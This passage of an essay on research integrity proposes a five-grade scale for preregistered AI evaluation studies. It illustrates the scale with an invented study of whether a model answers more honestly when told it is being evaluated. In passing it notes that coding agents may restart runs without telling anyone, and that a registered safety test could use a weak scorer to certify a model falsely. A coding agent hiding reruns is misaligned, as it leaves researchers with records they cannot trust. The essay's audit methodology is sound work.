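| The plan and results reached GitHub together | The researcher worked offline | An outside timestamp |
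| Someone rewrote the history after the plan | The researcher removed an API key | The plan file's old ID |
| Two nearly identical registrations exist | The first had a mistake that the registry couldn't correct | Both texts and the reason for the second |
| The paper's main measure is not in the plan | A long project had several aims | The result on the registered measure |
| The code changed after data collection began | The researcher fixed a bug | Results from both versions |
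| The provider counted more calls than the ledger | Another project used the same key | Usage by day, and the other project's records |
| The paper reports no deviations at all | The study was simple and the script was locked | The ledger and the raw answers |

Several unexplained signs together are much more worrying than one. Before publishing anything, the auditor should write to the researcher, quote the relevant passages and allow a couple of weeks for a reply. If the researcher doesn't correct a serious error, the auditor may have trouble getting a journal to act. The TARG group mentions a project that sent 58 letters about misreported trials to five leading medical journals, and only three of the journals were willing to publish such letters. Many independent studies aren't published in a journal, so a public comment next to the paper may be the only option.

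### Five grades

The word "preregistered" is currently used both for a file with an unverifiable date and for a plan that reviewers accepted a year before the results. The scale below is a proposed way to tell them apart, and no registry or journal has adopted it. Each grade above 1 also requires everything in the grade below. The costs are rough estimates for a study the size of the invented example.

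| Grade | Evidence required | Extra cost to one person | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no plan | None | None | Nothing |
| 1: plan in the repository only | A plan that fixes the test and the verdict, in a commit before the results | Half a day to a day of writing | Misremembering the prediction, if the researcher is honest |
| 2: public plan with an outside date | A plan anyone can read, with an outside date before the first reported call, and a list of any related plans | Under an hour; free | Writing the plan, or secretly changing it, after that date |
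| 3: full record | A run ledger, all pilot results, the raw answers, and an analysis script whose hash is in the plan | One to three days, mostly programming | Forgotten reruns, unnoticed changes to the analysis, and passing off the best pilot result as typical |
| 4, by unknown results | Level 5 or 6: a model released after registration, or questions the researcher could not have run | One more run, and days or weeks of waiting | Choosing the plan because a secret run had worked |
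| 4, by review | Acceptance of the plan, before data collection, by reviewers whom the researcher did not choose | Often several months; usually free | Hiding a null result, and design flaws that a competent reviewer would notice |

Grade 3 still depends partly on the researcher's honesty, because they could leave out runs made under another account. It mainly protects against self-deception and against coding agents that restart runs without telling anyone. It also makes lying harder, because the ledger, raw answers and call count would all have to agree.

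The two routes to Grade 4 solve different problems, so a paper should state which one the researcher took. Testing a future model rules out a secret search on that model but doesn't improve a bad design. Reviewers can improve the design, but they can't tell whether the researcher has already run the study. They do reduce the temptation to run it early, because acceptance doesn't depend on the result. A critic chosen by the researcher doesn't count towards Grade 4, because the researcher could ask three people and name only the kindest. The paper should still name the critic and link to the comments.

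Each claim in a paper gets its own grade, which is the highest one for which all the required evidence is present. A plan that leaves the verdict open earns Grade 0 whatever its date, as does any analysis that a deviation has made exploratory. Under these rules, some of the individual experiments in the Protzko paper might have earned Grade 2, but the claim in its title would have earned Grade 0.

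The wording in the paper should match the grade.

| Grade | Wording a paper may use | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "This analysis is exploratory." | "As predicted" |
| 1 | "I wrote a plan before the study, but its date cannot be verified." | "Preregistered" |
| 2 | "I preregistered this test on 5 October 2026", with a link | "All analyses were preregistered", unless every one was |
| 3 | "I preregistered this test and its code, and I report every run." | "No results existed before registration" |
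| 4 | "I preregistered this test before the model was released", or "Reviewers accepted this plan before I collected data" | "Confirmed", if the registered verdict was anything else |

Grade 1 work doesn't qualify as "preregistered", even when the researcher is honest, because readers take the word to mean that somebody could check the date, and nobody can do that with only a Git commit. The admission about the freeze date in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* already comes close to the suggested wording. Reaching Grade 2 takes less than an hour, so few researchers who have written a plan will have a good reason to stop at Grade 1.

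### Grading the invented study twice

The full version of the study, described so far, includes the OSF registration, the ledger and the locked script. Suppose the researcher had instead done a sparse version, with less paperwork. They commit a plan to the repository on 5 October but don't register it. They write the analysis script on 8 October, after reading some of the judge's replies, so it handles the commas correctly from the start. They upload everything on 9 October and don't mention the pilot.

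| Analysis | Sparse version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Grade 1: drop of 4.0 points, p = 0.02 | Grade 3: drop of 3.1 points, p = 0.07 |
| Main test after the parsing fix | No separate result | Grade 0: drop of 4.0 points, p = 0.02 |
| Larger drop on medical questions | Grade 0 | Grade 0 |
| Test on the next version of examplechat | Not planned | Grade 4, by unknown results, once the researcher runs it |

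Both versions contain the same answers from the model, and 4.0 points is the better estimate in both. But a reader of the sparse version can't tell whether the researcher wrote one script or ten, or whether the plan existed on 5 October. The sparse version still looks more convincing to a casual reader, because it has one significant result and no awkward explanation, while the full version has an inconclusive result and an admitted bug. If readers reward the sparse version for this, researchers will learn to keep fewer records.

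The abstract of the full version could say:

> In a preregistered test, examplechat-2026-09-14's rate of false answers was 3.1 percentage points lower when the model was told that it was being evaluated (p = 0.07). This result is inconclusive under the registered rule. After seeing the result, I found and corrected a parsing error, which increased the difference to 4.0 points (p = 0.02). I will run a preregistered test on the next version of the model.

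The sparse version could report the 4.0 points and the p-value, but would have to add that nobody can verify the date of the plan and that the researcher wrote the script after seeing some of the data. It should also disclose the six wordings in the pilot. Grade 1 doesn't require this, but leaving it out would mislead readers about how the researcher chose the notice.

### What readers, funders and mentoring programmes can ask for

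The grade a reader should expect depends on the claim and on what people will do with it. A claim that a model can be made to reveal a password needs no grade if others can repeat the attack. Grade 2 is a reasonable minimum for a rate that people will quote, such as how often a model gives false answers. A company that would rely on a claim that a safeguard works should ask for Grade 4 and preferably also a replication by someone else.

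Funders could require Grade 2 for the main claim of any confirmatory study they pay for, since it adds little work, and offer to pay for the extra days that Grade 3 takes. The final payment should depend on a complete report, not on a positive result. Funders are also in a good position to pay for audits. The Transparent Psi Project had promised independent auditors, but every quote it received from independent IT auditors exceeded its budget, so it used one with ties to a participating laboratory. An audit that takes two hours of someone's time would be far cheaper. At $100 an hour, a funder with 20 projects could audit five of them, chosen at random, for $1,000. Researchers who know they might be audited will probably keep better records from the start.

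Programmes that train new safety researchers could have participants audit one another's work. The TARG reviewers had no expertise in the subjects of the papers they checked, and one was a PhD student, so participants could probably audit work outside their own topic. The TARG group did not test whether experts would do better. The organisers should assign the pairs, because friends may be lenient with each other. A programme with 20 participants would need about 40 hours for all the audits.

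The audit is most useful while the researcher can still correct the paper. Journals later published 12 manuscripts from the TARG study, whose authors fully addressed 31 of the 59 reviewer comments and partly addressed another 10. For three of the manuscripts, they largely ignored the reviewers, so someone has to check the revised version too.

Funders and programmes should not require a grade for exploratory work. A participant who spends three months looking for a phenomenon and reports the work as exploratory has done nothing wrong. A rule that every project must reach Grade 2 would encourage people to register trivial predictions.

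### When a grade becomes a badge

A high grade can make a weak study look strong. A researcher could register a safety test before a model's release and score the answers with the keyword search from the rewording study, which missed most of the unsafe answers. The researcher could then report that the model is safe and earn Grade 4, with a complete ledger and no deviations. The requirements for Grades 1 to 3 also wouldn't have caught the flaw in the invented study's second test, which could pass even if the notice only made the model decline more questions.

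Hullman draws a broader lesson from the Protzko case: "don't expect these practices to transform your results into solid science". Andrew Gelman replies that preregistration, like other statistical tools, can improve good science but can't rescue bad science. Hullman goes further and suspects that the open science movement may do harm by encouraging people to signal rigour. That seems too pessimistic about registration itself. As *An own-goal in replication science* points out, the registration apparently revealed the change of purpose. But Hullman is right that a label can stop people from looking, and journals' preregistration badges illustrate the risk. Most of the early badge-winning studies that Claesen and colleagues checked had undisclosed deviations, and none of the 21 manuscripts in the TARG study met the criteria for a badge at submission.

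Coding agents make the problem worse because they can write a detailed plan, a ledger and a tidy repository in an afternoon. The amount of documentation used to be a rough sign of effort, but readers can now infer very little from it. An auditor should give no credit for length and should check that the records agree with one another.

Whoever publishes a grade should include the auditor's name, the date of the audit and the claim it covers, to make the grade harder to misuse. Researchers who grade their own work should label the grade as their own. Each grade should come with a short assessment of the design, including the sample size, how well the judge agreed with human labels, and the most plausible way the result could be misleading. In the invented study, the most plausible way is that the notice may work as a request to be careful and have nothing to do with evaluation. An auditor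 who doesn't know enough to judge the design should say so and leave that part to someone who does.
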